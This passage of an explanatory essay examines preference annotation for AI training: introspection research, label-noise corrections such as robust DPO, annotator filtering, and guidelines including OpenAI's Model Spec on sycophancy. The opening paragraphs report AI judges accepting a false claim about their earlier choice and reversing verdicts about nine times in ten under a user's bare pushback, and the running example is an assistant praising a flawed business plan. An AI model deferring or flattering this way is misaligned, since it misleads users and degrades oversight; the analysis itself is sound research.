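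When Wu had the judges first give only a letter, without reasoning, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Some judges therefore seem to have caught the error by comparing the statement with their own written reasoning. Six judges still rejected it almost every time, perhaps because they reread the two responses.

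In another version, the message correctly identified the judge's choice but said the other response was much better and asked the judge to reconsider. Among the thirteen judges with usable results, the typical acceptance rate was 91 percent. A judge that changes its verdict nine times in ten without being given a new argument is a poor check on flattery, although deferring to a user's opinion differs from forgetting an earlier choice, and reconsidering could sometimes be right. The fifteen models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer judges may behave differently.

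### Can explaining a judgement make it worse?

Decades earlier, psychologists had found people inventing reasons for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known experiment, as Wu recounts it, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they instead cited differences they thought they saw in the stockings.

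The experiment is a harsh test because the stockings were identical, so people had no good reason to prefer one. Responses A and B differ, so an annotator's explanation has a better chance of being right. The bias may also not always be towards the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, mentions reports of a bias towards the middle too. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, a review ten years later objected to Nisbett and Wilson's use of the word "process" and argued that clear tests of introspection are hard to devise. In 2002 Wilson conceded that the original claims had gone too far.

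Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can know the contents of their minds, such as feelings, even if they can't observe the processes behind them. On that view, Ruth can reliably report that response A bothers her, but not why. If she blames its length, the designers could shorten the praise without making it any less hollow.

Asking for reasons may also change the judgement itself. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than those who did not. A second study, in which 243 students considered college courses, found the same effect. In a follow-up, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) explain that people may think of whichever reasons come to mind most easily, then adjust their attitude to fit them. They acknowledge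 that the new attitude could be better informed, but argue that people often form satisfactory preferences without analysing their reasons.

Experts may not be the right standard for jam. A company that wants to know what people enjoy has no reason to mark down a student for disagreeing with a professional taster. For annotation, the result suggests caution about when to ask for an explanation. If Ruth writes one before choosing, it could lead her to give more weight to whatever is easy to describe, such as headings or spelling, and less to a faint sense that the praise is empty. If she explains afterwards, the explanation can't alter that label, though it may still influence the next one. For catching factual errors, however, deliberately checking each claim should usually help.

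### Telling an unnamed flaw from an empty answer

Even if annotators' stated reasons are unreliable, designers can still check how a judgement varies with the circumstances. Suppose annotators could mark a response as "off" without saying why. If the mark reflects something in the text, the same annotator should tend to make it again when shown the same pair of responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with 15 to 20 repeats per annotator and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repetition usually exposes people who click at random, but with 20 repeated binary choices a guesser would still match at least 14 about 6 percent of the time. An annotator who always picks the longer response would pass easily, and so would Ruth when she chooses A under the guidelines.

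The test can also reject faint but real reactions. Suppose each of 1,000 annotators chooses B with a probability of 60 percent every time they see the pair. Any one of them would repeat the same choice only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which looks like guessing, yet the group's share for B would nearly always fall between 57 and 63 percent. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found such stability in real preferences about how chatbots place advertisements in their responses. When it split the judgements into random halves, the results of the halves correlated at about 0.97. A stable total doesn't tell us whether individual annotators had firm views.

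Reversing the order of the two responses shows whether annotators favour one side of the screen. It would have exposed the position effect in the stockings experiment, where asking people for their reasons did not. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. That is reassuring about similarity ratings, but on a preference scale a one-point shift can turn a slight preference into a tie. Order reversal also can't detect a bias towards features of the text itself, such as bullet points.

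Designers can test whether a judgement depends on incidental phrasing by rewording the question they put to annotators, for example by asking how "dangerous" a request is instead of how "harmful". In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new people answered slightly reworded questions about how likely something was, and their average answers correlated at 0.97 with the original averages. Again, these are averages, and they concern probabilities. Rewording the response itself is riskier, because the flaw in response A may lie in its phrasing. A paraphrase could remove the hollow praise and Ruth's unease with it, and the designers would wrongly conclude that her unease was baseless.

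Agreement among annotators who haven't spoken to each other is probably the most useful sign that an unexplained reaction is caused by something in the response. If Ruth and Omar each mark 10 percent of responses as off, they would both mark the same response about 1 percent of the time by chance. If they both mark the same 5 percent, kappa is 0.44, and something in those responses is probably causing the agreement. The cause might still be a shared prejudice, such as one against a dialect. This test will also miss real flaws that only one annotator in fifty has the experience to sense.

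None of these checks detects when annotators interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could give the same answers on every repeat, in either order and under most rewordings. Their disagreement would look like a conflict of values, though they might agree completely if the guidelines specified which quality to judge. Annotators who share an interpretation would also agree with one another, which could make that interpretation look correct.

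Researchers can look for different readings with statistical methods that find items on which groups diverge even though their other answers are similar. They can also interview annotators, as Jafari and colleagues did with the three psychiatrists. Annotators may invent reasons in interviews too, but designers can check their explanations against new choices. If Ruth says that by "helpful" she means supportive, she should tend to prefer the more supportive response in new pairs, even when the other response is longer and better laid out.

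## What does label noise do, and can it be corrected?

What label noise does to a reward model depends on whether annotators' slips fall at random or lean the same way.

Suppose careful annotators would choose A with probability p, and every label then has the same chance e of flipping to the other response. A label says A if the annotator preferred A and the label didn't flip, or preferred B and it did:

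observed share for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Suppose careful annotators prefer response A with probability p = 0.9, and each label flips with probability e = 0.2. A then gets 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74 of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a share of 0.9 gives a score gap of about 2.20 and a share of 0.74 gives a gap of 1.05, so the reward model learns less than half of the real gap. It still scores A higher, because the response that most careful annotators prefer keeps its majority as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

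Random flips shrink large reward gaps the most. If a fifth of labels flip, no response can win more than 80 percent of them, so the learned gap can't exceed 1.39, however bad the losing response is. Dangerous medical advice then looks only slightly worse than an answer that nine in ten people would reject. Noise also increases the number of labels needed for training. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) calculate that, for a simplified assistant, training on noisy labels takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as training on clean ones, where e is the flip rate. This works out to 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20 percent and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

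### Mistakes that annotators share

Suppose 70 percent of annotators miss the flattery in response A's comments on the business plan and choose A 80 percent of the time. The other 30 percent sense that the praise is hollow and choose A only 10 percent of the time. A's share of the labels is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. If everyone would choose like the 30 percent after a careful reading, A should get only 10 percent of the labels, but it gets a majority.

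More labels only make this verdict more certain. The majority among 11 annotators would favour A about 73 percent of the time, among 101 about 97 percent, and among 1,001 practically always. Later training can also turn A's 59 percent share into a much larger one. B would win only if more than 43 percent of annotators sensed the flaw.

The minority still has some effect because its members, unlike Ruth, acted on their unease. Without them, A would have had 80 percent of the labels and a lead of 1.39 instead of 0.36.

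Annotators can make errors in a consistent direction for reasons unrelated to the text. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that changes in an annotator's state during the work may shift the labels systematically. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated several biases in the human ratings used to train a system that combines AI judges' scores. The system tolerated some noise, but did much worse when annotators rated everything too high or too low, or compressed their ratings into part of the scale. Preference labels avoid the problem of uniformly high or low ratings, because an annotator who rates everything two points too high still ranks any two responses in the same order.

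### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by randomly reversing some of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF. He trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data, then tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. The reward margin is the average amount by which the preferred response outscores the rejected one. The smaller model's margin halved when about 16.3 percent of the training labels were reversed, and the larger model's halved at about 32.6 percent.

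Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with a tenth of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with a fifth and 4.5 points with three tenths. With half reversed, the labels contained no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points to about the level of guessing. Wu warns that a company watching only accuracy would miss the damage.

The flip formula predicts much of this, since random flips shrink the gaps between scores but preserve their order. A small gap should halve when 25 percent of labels flip, and a large gap should halve at a lower flip rate. Smaller gaps are also easy to offset, because halving every score affects the assistant in the same way as doubling β, the weight of the drift penalty.

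More worryingly, the reward models trained with a tenth of the labels reversed ranked 11 percent of test pairs differently from those trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6 percent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5 percent from wrong to right. Simply retraining on the original labels might also have changed some of these rankings.

Wu also reversed 30 percent of the labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins (clear cases) or those with the smallest (close calls). Reversing the close calls nearly eliminated the reward margin in both models, while reversing the clear cases left it largely intact. In the small model, reversing close calls changed 40 percent of rankings, compared with 23 percent for clear cases. This is surprising because the Bradley-Terry penalty is harshest on confident mistakes. Wu suggests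 that models learn disproportionately from close calls, but the experiment doesn't test this. If the result holds more widely, it matters for unnamed flaws, since a faint unease is most likely to change an annotator's choice when the two responses are otherwise close.

Wu tested whether bad labels lead to worse responses by using best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses. A Gemma model generated 64 responses to each of 200 requests, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. Selection raised that score by 0.335 when the selecting model was also trained on the original labels, and by almost nothing when half of the selecting model's labels were wrong. The scores that the model with half-wrong labels gave its own picks still rose as N grew.

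With any scoring system, the top score would usually rise as the number of candidates grew from eight to 64, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight. No improvement would be expected when half the labels are wrong, either. The benefit also shrank progressively as Wu reversed more labels, which is more informative. But the judge had learned from HH-RLHF too, so this test could not expose a flaw that the original annotators had missed.

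### Correcting for an assumed error rate

Designers who know the flip rate can adjust the training penalty. Let L(A) be the ordinary penalty for a label that says A, and L(B) the penalty for one that says B. If the model scores A higher by 0.8, these are 0.37 and 1.17. Label smoothing, known as conservative DPO when applied to DPO, mixes the two. For a label that says A:

smoothed penalty = (1 − e) × L(A) + e × L(B)

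Mixing in the opposite label stops the model from becoming too sure of any one label, but it doesn't recover the true preference. On average, it has the same effect as flipping a further share e of the labels, so the gap that noise had cut from 2.20 to 1.05 would fall again, to 0.59.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the opposite label's penalty instead, in a method they call robust DPO:

robust penalty = [(1 − e) × L(A) − e × L(B)] / (1 − 2e)

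With e at 0.2, the penalty is now 0.10 for a label for A and 1.44 for a label for B. If A is the right answer, 80 percent of labels are for A and 20 percent are for B, so the average penalty is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.44 = 0.37, the same as with clean labels. A flipped label pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than in ordinary DPO, but correct labels outnumber flipped ones.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews with 40 percent of the preference labels reversed. A sentiment classifier had determined the original labels, so the correct ones were known. The same classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.99 after robust DPO, 0.88 after ordinary DPO and 0.83 after label smoothing. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, the researchers reversed no labels but assumed a flip rate of 10 percent. With robust DPO, the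 win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model improved by 51 percent over its starting point, compared with 46 percent for ordinary DPO and 39 percent for label smoothing.

Another approach is to have the model predict the noisy label. If P is the probability that careful annotators would make the recorded choice, according to the model, the penalty becomes:

noise-aware penalty = −log(e + (1 − 2e)P)

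Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use a penalty that differs from this only by a constant. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue data from Anthropic with 40 percent of the labels reversed. GPT-5 chose the trained model's responses over the starting model's 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 84.4 percent for robust DPO, the earlier correction, and 69.8 percent for ordinary DPO.

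Wang and colleagues prove that designers don't need to know the exact flip rate, as long as they assume one that is at or above the true rate and below one half. Their proof assumes that one response in each pair is truly better and that every careful annotator would choose it. Suppose instead that annotators really disagree, with 59 percent preferring response A and 41 percent preferring B. A designer who assumes a flip rate of 41 percent or more, to be safe, treats the whole minority as errors, and the best-fitting model gives A a 100 percent probability of being preferred.

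The table compares the corrections when designers assume a flip rate of 20 percent. In the middle column, random flips have reduced A's share from 90 to 74 percent. The last column covers the business plan.

| Penalty | Learned share for A, random flips | Learned share for A, business plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 59% |
| Smoothed | 64% | 55% |
| Robust or noise-aware | 90% | 65% |
| What careful annotators would choose | 90% | 10% |

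Robust DPO and the noise-aware penalty recover the right answer from random flips, but on the business plan they move further from it.

The noise-aware penalty also weakens labels to which the model assigns a low probability. With e at 0.2, a label that the model gave a 10 percent chance has less than a quarter of the effect on the score gap that it would have in ordinary DPO. A label that the model gave a 90 percent chance keeps almost three quarters of its effect. This makes sense if unexpected labels are mostly mistakes, but it can also weaken labels from annotators who noticed something others missed.

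### Error rates that depend on the content

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that existing corrections mostly assume uniform error rates, although complex or ambiguous requests produce more disagreement. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the noise-aware penalty but estimate a separate flip rate e for each pair. The estimate uses the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is to the assistant, and the scores implied by the assistant's probabilities. Training alternates between improving this estimate and improving the assistant. If the estimated e exceeds one half, the method in effect reverses the label.

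The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, after reversing 40 percent of the labels. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with it ranked 79 percent of test pairs correctly, compared with 65 percent for ordinary DPO and 64 percent for robust DPO. Its responses won 68.5 percent of comparisons with the starting model's, while ordinary DPO's won 56.1 percent. But the researchers had chosen which labels to reverse using a formula of the same general type as the one their method estimates. When they used the method to train a smaller model on the original labels, it ranked more test pairs correctly than ordinary DPO did, but its win rate was about the same, at 66.9 percent compared with 67.0. The method seems to work very well when mistakes follow a pattern that its designers anticipated.

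A correction that assumes the wrong pattern of label noise can do worse than no correction. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to length, so that shorter responses tended to win. When at least 20 percent of labels were wrong, Dr.DPO, a noise-robust method, did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's own method, which learns more cautiously from pairs whose score gap is fragile, declined gradually as noise increased. A gap could also be fragile because only a few annotators sense an unnamed flaw in a response.

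Labels alone don't determine the error rate. If 74 percent of labels favor response A, the true preference for A could be 90 percent with a fifth of labels flipped, 98 percent with a quarter flipped, or 74 percent with none flipped. Wang and colleagues cite noise rates of 20 to 40 percent in real preference data. Wu infers a rate of 10 to 15 percent for HH-RLHF from the 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. The same agreement could mean that 37 percent of the labels are wrong, if the researchers were always right, or about a quarter, if both groups made errors independently and equally often. If the two groups wanted different things from an assistant, there might be no errors.

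*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that when label error rates vary with the content, no method can guarantee a model error below a level proportional to the average noise rate without clean examples or strong assumptions about the data. Ordinary training achieves the best possible guarantee. A correction can do better in practice, but only if its additional assumptions are right.

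Collecting several labels per pair helps in some cases. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) describes earlier work showing that three informative labels per item can be enough to identify error rates. These methods generally need annotators to err independently, but the 70 percent who miss the flattery share a blind spot. Examples with clean labels would help with the business plan if the designers knew someone who could recognise hollow praise, but they may not know whom to ask about a flaw no one has named.

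### Who gets filtered out?

Designers can remove labels or annotators they distrust instead of adjusting the penalty. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced the dataset, reports that the vendor removed annotators who were "untrusted" or consistently disagreed with others. The makers collected up to five judgements per response and kept the three that agreed most. Together, the checks removed about half of the annotations. Kappa for helpfulness reached 0.706, whereas Zhang and colleagues calculated 0.389 from the individual labels behind the dataset.

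Part of such a rise is automatic. When the only options are A and B, any five annotators include three who agree, so keeping those three would produce perfect agreement even if all five had tossed coins. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) applies the same rule to preference labels and also drops pairs on which the remaining three differ widely, on the grounds that such tasks were too subjective or that annotators missed something important. If some annotators did miss something, another may have noticed it, and the rule discards that person's label too.

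Giving doubtful labels less weight is gentler than removing them. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct, using each estimate to improve the other. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does something similar and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. Adding this method to DPO on MultiPref raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 35.6 to 38.3 percent. A Qwen model's score rose from 50.8 to 52.0 percent on the same benchmark but fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests.

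Their method also raised the share of MultiPref pairs classed as ties from 12 to 29 percent, and the researchers left ties out of training. They see this as removing noise, but if annotators split because only some of them noticed a flaw, the pair may be one of the few that contain any information about the flaw.

Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has one true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. An annotator's reliability is how often her labels match that preference. Suppose a quarter of all pairs resemble the business plan, and the method takes the flattering response as the true preference in each. On the other pairs, everyone matches the inferred preference 80 percent of the time. Annotators who miss the flattery also match it 80 percent of the time on the flattering pairs, so they score 80 percent overall. Those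 who notice the flattery match it only 10 percent of the time on those pairs, so they score 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 62.5 percent. A company that removes the least reliable annotators will therefore remove the annotators who notice the flattery first.

Keeping every annotator has a drawback too, because real data also contains careless labels and spam. *RE-PO* lists low-effort and adversarial feedback among the sources of noise. The table shows how filtering and spam would each change A's share on the business plan if A is also the longer response.

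| Who supplies the labels | Share for A |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the original example | 59% |
| The same people, without half of those who sense the flaw | 68% |
| Only those who miss the flaw | 80% |
| The original mix, with 15% of labels from random clickers | 58% |
| The original mix, with 15% of labels from people who always pick the longer response | 65% |

Annotators who click at random do little harm here, but those who answer from a fixed habit do nearly as much harm as removing half of the perceptive minority. Scoring low on agreement with the majority doesn't prove that an annotator is perceptive. Someone who misread the guidelines or dislikes a dialect will also score low, and removing that person's labels may improve the data.

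*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filters can tell spammers from dissenters. It used two datasets whose makers had already identified spammers through other checks: the DICES safety ratings, with 19 spammers among 123 annotators, and a survey of crowdworkers, with 40 among 207. Three common filters scored annotators on their answers alone, and the researchers removed the lowest scorers.

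On DICES, two of the filters classified annotators more accurately than removing nobody would have, but only while they removed less than a tenth of annotators. On the survey, none of the filters did. Once the filters removed more than about 5 percent of annotators, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine participants. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A filter for unusual answers can therefore keep someone who always clicks "no" and remove someone who thought about the question and disagreed. The evidence covers only two datasets, neither made up of preference pairs, and the original spammer labels may contain mistakes.

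Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence that doesn't depend on agreement, such as the time spent on each task and answers to test questions with known answers. Showing an annotator the same few pairs twice can expose random clicking. Test questions are safest on plain matters of fact. If a designer missed the flattery in the business plan example and marked A as the correct answer, most of the annotators who sensed the flaw would fail the question.

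## What do annotation guidelines make visible, and what do they hide?

Like someone writing an answer key, the people who write annotation guidelines decide much of what makes a response good. They choose the criteria, define them, say which takes priority when two conflict, and settle awkward cases. Annotators then apply these decisions. Ruth chose response A because her guidelines called for a friendly, encouraging tone. Under other guidelines, she might have chosen B without changing her mind about either response.

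### What companies tell annotators to look for

OpenAI told the annotators for InstructGPT to check that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. It explained "helpful" with examples, such as answering the question a user meant to ask and remembering that "football" isn't always the American game. It told annotators to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks in the final evaluations. An annotator who found a response helpful but misleading therefore had reason to choose it when labeling training data but reject it in the evaluation.

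The annotators also scored each response's quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, such as whether it invented facts, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. None of the eleven mentioned flattery. OpenAI had originally asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because annotators had to speculate about how people would use the text. The narrower questions were easier to answer, but annotators could have used the old one to record a worry about the founder's savings. That worry is hard to record under "harmful advice", because response A's only advice is about a logo.

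In 2022, Anthropic's researchers instead left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined. As Coyne recounts, they hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller dataset with more checking, and they banned only a few workers for very poor work. Under this approach, Ruth could have marked down response A for a reason she couldn't state, while someone who simply likes long responses could have marked it up.

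For Sparrow, a chatbot from the same year, DeepMind asked annotators whether a response broke particular rules, such as those against threatening statements and financial advice. Separate rules make each verdict easier to check. Response A breaks neither of these rules, while response B, which warns about the missing budget, might break the one on financial advice. HelpSteer2 instead asked annotators for five scores: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An annotator who disliked the praise in response A could lower its helpfulness score, but none of the other four scores would show why.

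*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) sorts guidelines by two choices. Designers can ask a broad question, such as which response is better, or ask about specific qualities, and they can define their terms in detail or leave annotators to interpret them. Some of the definitions are very detailed. OpenAI told annotators of book summaries to prefer the present tense. For WebGPT, a model that answered questions using web searches, OpenAI listed criteria in order of priority and added that irrelevant information could move up the list in extreme cases. DeepMind told annotators for GopherCite that answers which require less reading are better, which runs against the usual preference for length.

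Kirk and colleagues recommend asking annotators a broad question when designers can't define their aim well, because it may capture important behaviour that nobody expected. However, annotators may then rely on shortcuts such as length. The advice seems right for flaws that nobody has named, since a list of specific qualities can include only what its writers thought of.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

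The newest public documents of this kind describe how a model should behave, not how an annotator should label. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains models towards the Spec and tests them against it, but that the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. OpenAI's annotators may therefore work from more detailed rules.

OpenAI (2025) published a version that October with a rule that closely fits the business plan. When users ask for a critique, the assistant should act as a "firm sounding board" rather than praise them excessively. In one example, a user wants an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. OpenAI marks a purely admiring response as a violation because it doesn't mention that the poem departs from the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The approved response is also full of admiration,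 but it suggests a sensory detail and mentions the syllables.

An annotator with this example in mind would probably reject response A, which never mentions the missing budget. A third response could repeat all of A's praise and add one sentence about the budget. It would then do what the approved haiku response does, but its praise would still suit any plan. Annotators learn from the example to notice an omission they can check, and perhaps to stop evaluating the response once they have checked it.

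On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The company also retired most of its detailed style guidance. An earlier version, summarised in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, made a warm, empathetic manner the default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer.

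If style follows preference, users' taste for flattery could shape the model's answers again. The new Spec has a safeguard against this. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. It may take a side if someone asks it to, but otherwise it should approach questions objectively. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

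Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the retired material included whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he doesn't regard as matters of style. His objection partly applies to annotation too. Praise that would suit any plan reads like a stylistic fault, but it may show that the assistant hasn't thought about this founder at all. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases, though OpenAI says it aims to choose examples close to a difficult boundary.

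### Whose judgement should the label express?

Guidelines can define every criterion and still leave annotators unsure whose view they are meant to give. Coyne describes three roles in which annotators extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence or exercise authority. Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels. The table applies the roles to the business plan, with two rows for evidence because annotators can supply it about facts or about what a community prefers.

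| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask about A and B | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who tend to judge as the designers do | Which best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers | One winner |
| Evidence about facts | People who have run or financed small firms | Given what you know, which is right about the plan's prospects? | See whether annotators agree | Usually one winner |
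| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample of founders | Which would most founders prefer? | Neither of the checks above | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should an assistant be allowed to praise a plan like this? | Neither of the checks above | A rule people can accept as fair, perhaps a majority vote |

Suppose 59 percent of annotators choose A, as in the earlier example. If the designers want annotators to extend the designers' own judgement, they may decide that A is flattery and overrule the result. If they want to know what founders prefer, the 59 percent is their answer. If the annotators have authority, the designers should accept A even if they dislike it, though Coyne allows that this authority has limits. Experienced investors asked about the facts would probably have chosen B.

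Coyne advises designers to split annotation into separate dimensions and pick a role for each. Tone has no right answer, and a company has a legitimate stake in how its product talks to people, so he would mostly leave tone to the designers. Whether the missing budget will make the plan fail is a factual question for people who know about business. The advice is sensible, but Ruth's complaint doesn't obviously belong to any one dimension. If the designers classify hollow praise as tone, they may overrule her, although the praise could cost the founder money. And nobody can set up a separate process for a flaw that hasn't been named yet. Coyne also leaves open how much weight each dimension should get, and points out that any single score already contains such a weighting.

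Real projects mix the roles of annotators. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, but the instruction to check for helpful, truthful and harmless responses didn't specify whether annotators should apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Coyne suspects that this kind of vagueness explains part of the low agreement in the field, and adds that annotators may be unable to say what is confusing them. Anthropic wanted independent judgements but ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which made the judgements slightly less independent.

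A company could recruit a cross-section of the public, remove everyone who disagrees with its designers, and present the labels as the public's choice. The designers would keep control while appearing to share responsibility for any harm. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering".

### Testing annotators against the designers' answers

Designers usually enforce their view with gold labels. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a flexible cutoff of 75 percent. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive requests, and the researchers wanted an average score of about 6 out of 7. The researchers also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. Coyne notices that this question is at odds with the other criteria, because it treats annotators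 as people who may know something the designers don't.

A few questions on such a test can decide who labels the data. Suppose candidates compare 20 pairs and must match the designers' choices on at least 15. On 16 ordinary pairs, every candidate matches the designers 80 percent of the time. The other four pairs resemble the business plan in the earlier example. As before, the 70 percent of candidates who miss the flattery choose the flattering response 80 percent of the time, and the 30 percent who sense it choose that response only 10 percent of the time.

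| Designers' answer on the four pairs | Pass rate, candidates who miss the flaw | Pass rate, candidates who sense it | Share for A among those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 59% |
| The flattering response | 80% | 23% | 72% |
| The critical response | 32% | 87% | 42% |

The wrong answer key raises A's share from 59 to 72 percent. The correct key helps more than many of the statistical corrections for label noise, because it turns a majority for A into a majority for B. But the designers can only write the correct key if they have recognised the flaw, and then they could also have described it in the guidelines.

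### Why agreement can rise while labels get worse

Designers often revise guidelines until annotators agree. Agreement shows that annotators are applying the same standard, but the labels are valid only if that standard measures what the designers care about.

Suppose the guidelines gain the rule "prefer the more detailed response", and response A is more detailed, but most careful readers would choose B. Before the rule, A gets 59 percent of the labels, and two randomly chosen annotators agree 52 percent of the time (0.59² + 0.41²). If 95 percent of annotators then follow the rule, agreement rises to about 90 percent, which anyone reading a quality report would see as a large improvement. But B's share of the labels has fallen from 41 to 5 percent, and the score gap in favour of A has grown from 0.36 to 2.94.

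A better rule would produce the same agreement. If the guidelines told annotators to prefer the response that identifies the plan's biggest gap, and 95 percent complied, agreement would again be about 90 percent, this time on B, so neither raw agreement nor kappa can be used to distinguish the two rules.

The rule about detail is plausible. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data, including finding longer answers more helpful and preferring fluent answers that are wrong. A guideline could require such a preference, and nobody would then count it as an error.

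Dropping disputed items is another way to raise agreement. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether assistants that remember users' preferences apply them only when appropriate. Three annotators judged each case, and the benchmark includes only those on which all three agreed. It leaves out, for example, cases where one annotator thought a distinctive format made a formal message more readable and another thought it unsuitable. That is reasonable for a test that needs clear answers, but it means an assistant could do well without being tested on the cases that divide people.

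Coyne cites a large literature on surveys in which tiny changes of wording substantially altered people's answers, and calls for experiments to measure how much instructions change preference labels. Comparing existing projects won't show how large this effect is, because they also differ in their annotators, models and requests. Agreement rose when the Safe RLHF researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, but that doesn't establish that the labels became more accurate.

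### The case for strict guidelines

Loose instructions can also be unfair to people. Suppose an annotator loses her job because her labels differ too often from an unwritten standard. She had no fair chance to meet it, and a written rule would at least have given her something to follow or dispute. Two founders with equally weak plans also have some claim to equally frank advice, but they may not get it if one annotator values candour and the next values encouragement.

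A good rule can also spread a skill. If an annotator who senses that the praise is hollow could explain why, and the designers added "check whether the praise would fit a different plan" to the guidelines, many other annotators could probably catch hollow praise too, even without years of reading business plans.

In its account of the Spec, OpenAI defends explicit rules mainly on grounds of accountability. It argues that a public rule lets people tell whether odd behaviour is a mistake or a choice, and gives staff a shared vocabulary for discussing it. "Be honest" isn't enough, because honesty can conflict with warmth. The Spec settles that conflict by allowing politeness but not white lies that amount to sycophancy. This rule would have given Ruth a good reason to choose B. OpenAI also reports that its staff often reach real consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely enough to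 see what they disagree about.

Coyne adds that when annotators merely extend the designers' judgement, the designers clearly remain responsible for harm. That argument seems strong to me where the company has already decided what it wants.

OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that explicit rules will never capture everything important about a model's behaviour. Strict guidelines therefore work best for flaws that people already understand. Designers can also have annotators answer a broad question before consulting the rules. If many annotators prefer response B at first but choose response A under the guidelines, the designers know that a rule is overriding something, but they still have to find out what.

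### An audit of 94 papers

Guidelines often begin as a sentence or two in a research paper about aligning AI with human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked whether such papers explain what values are. They started with four influential papers, including those on InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

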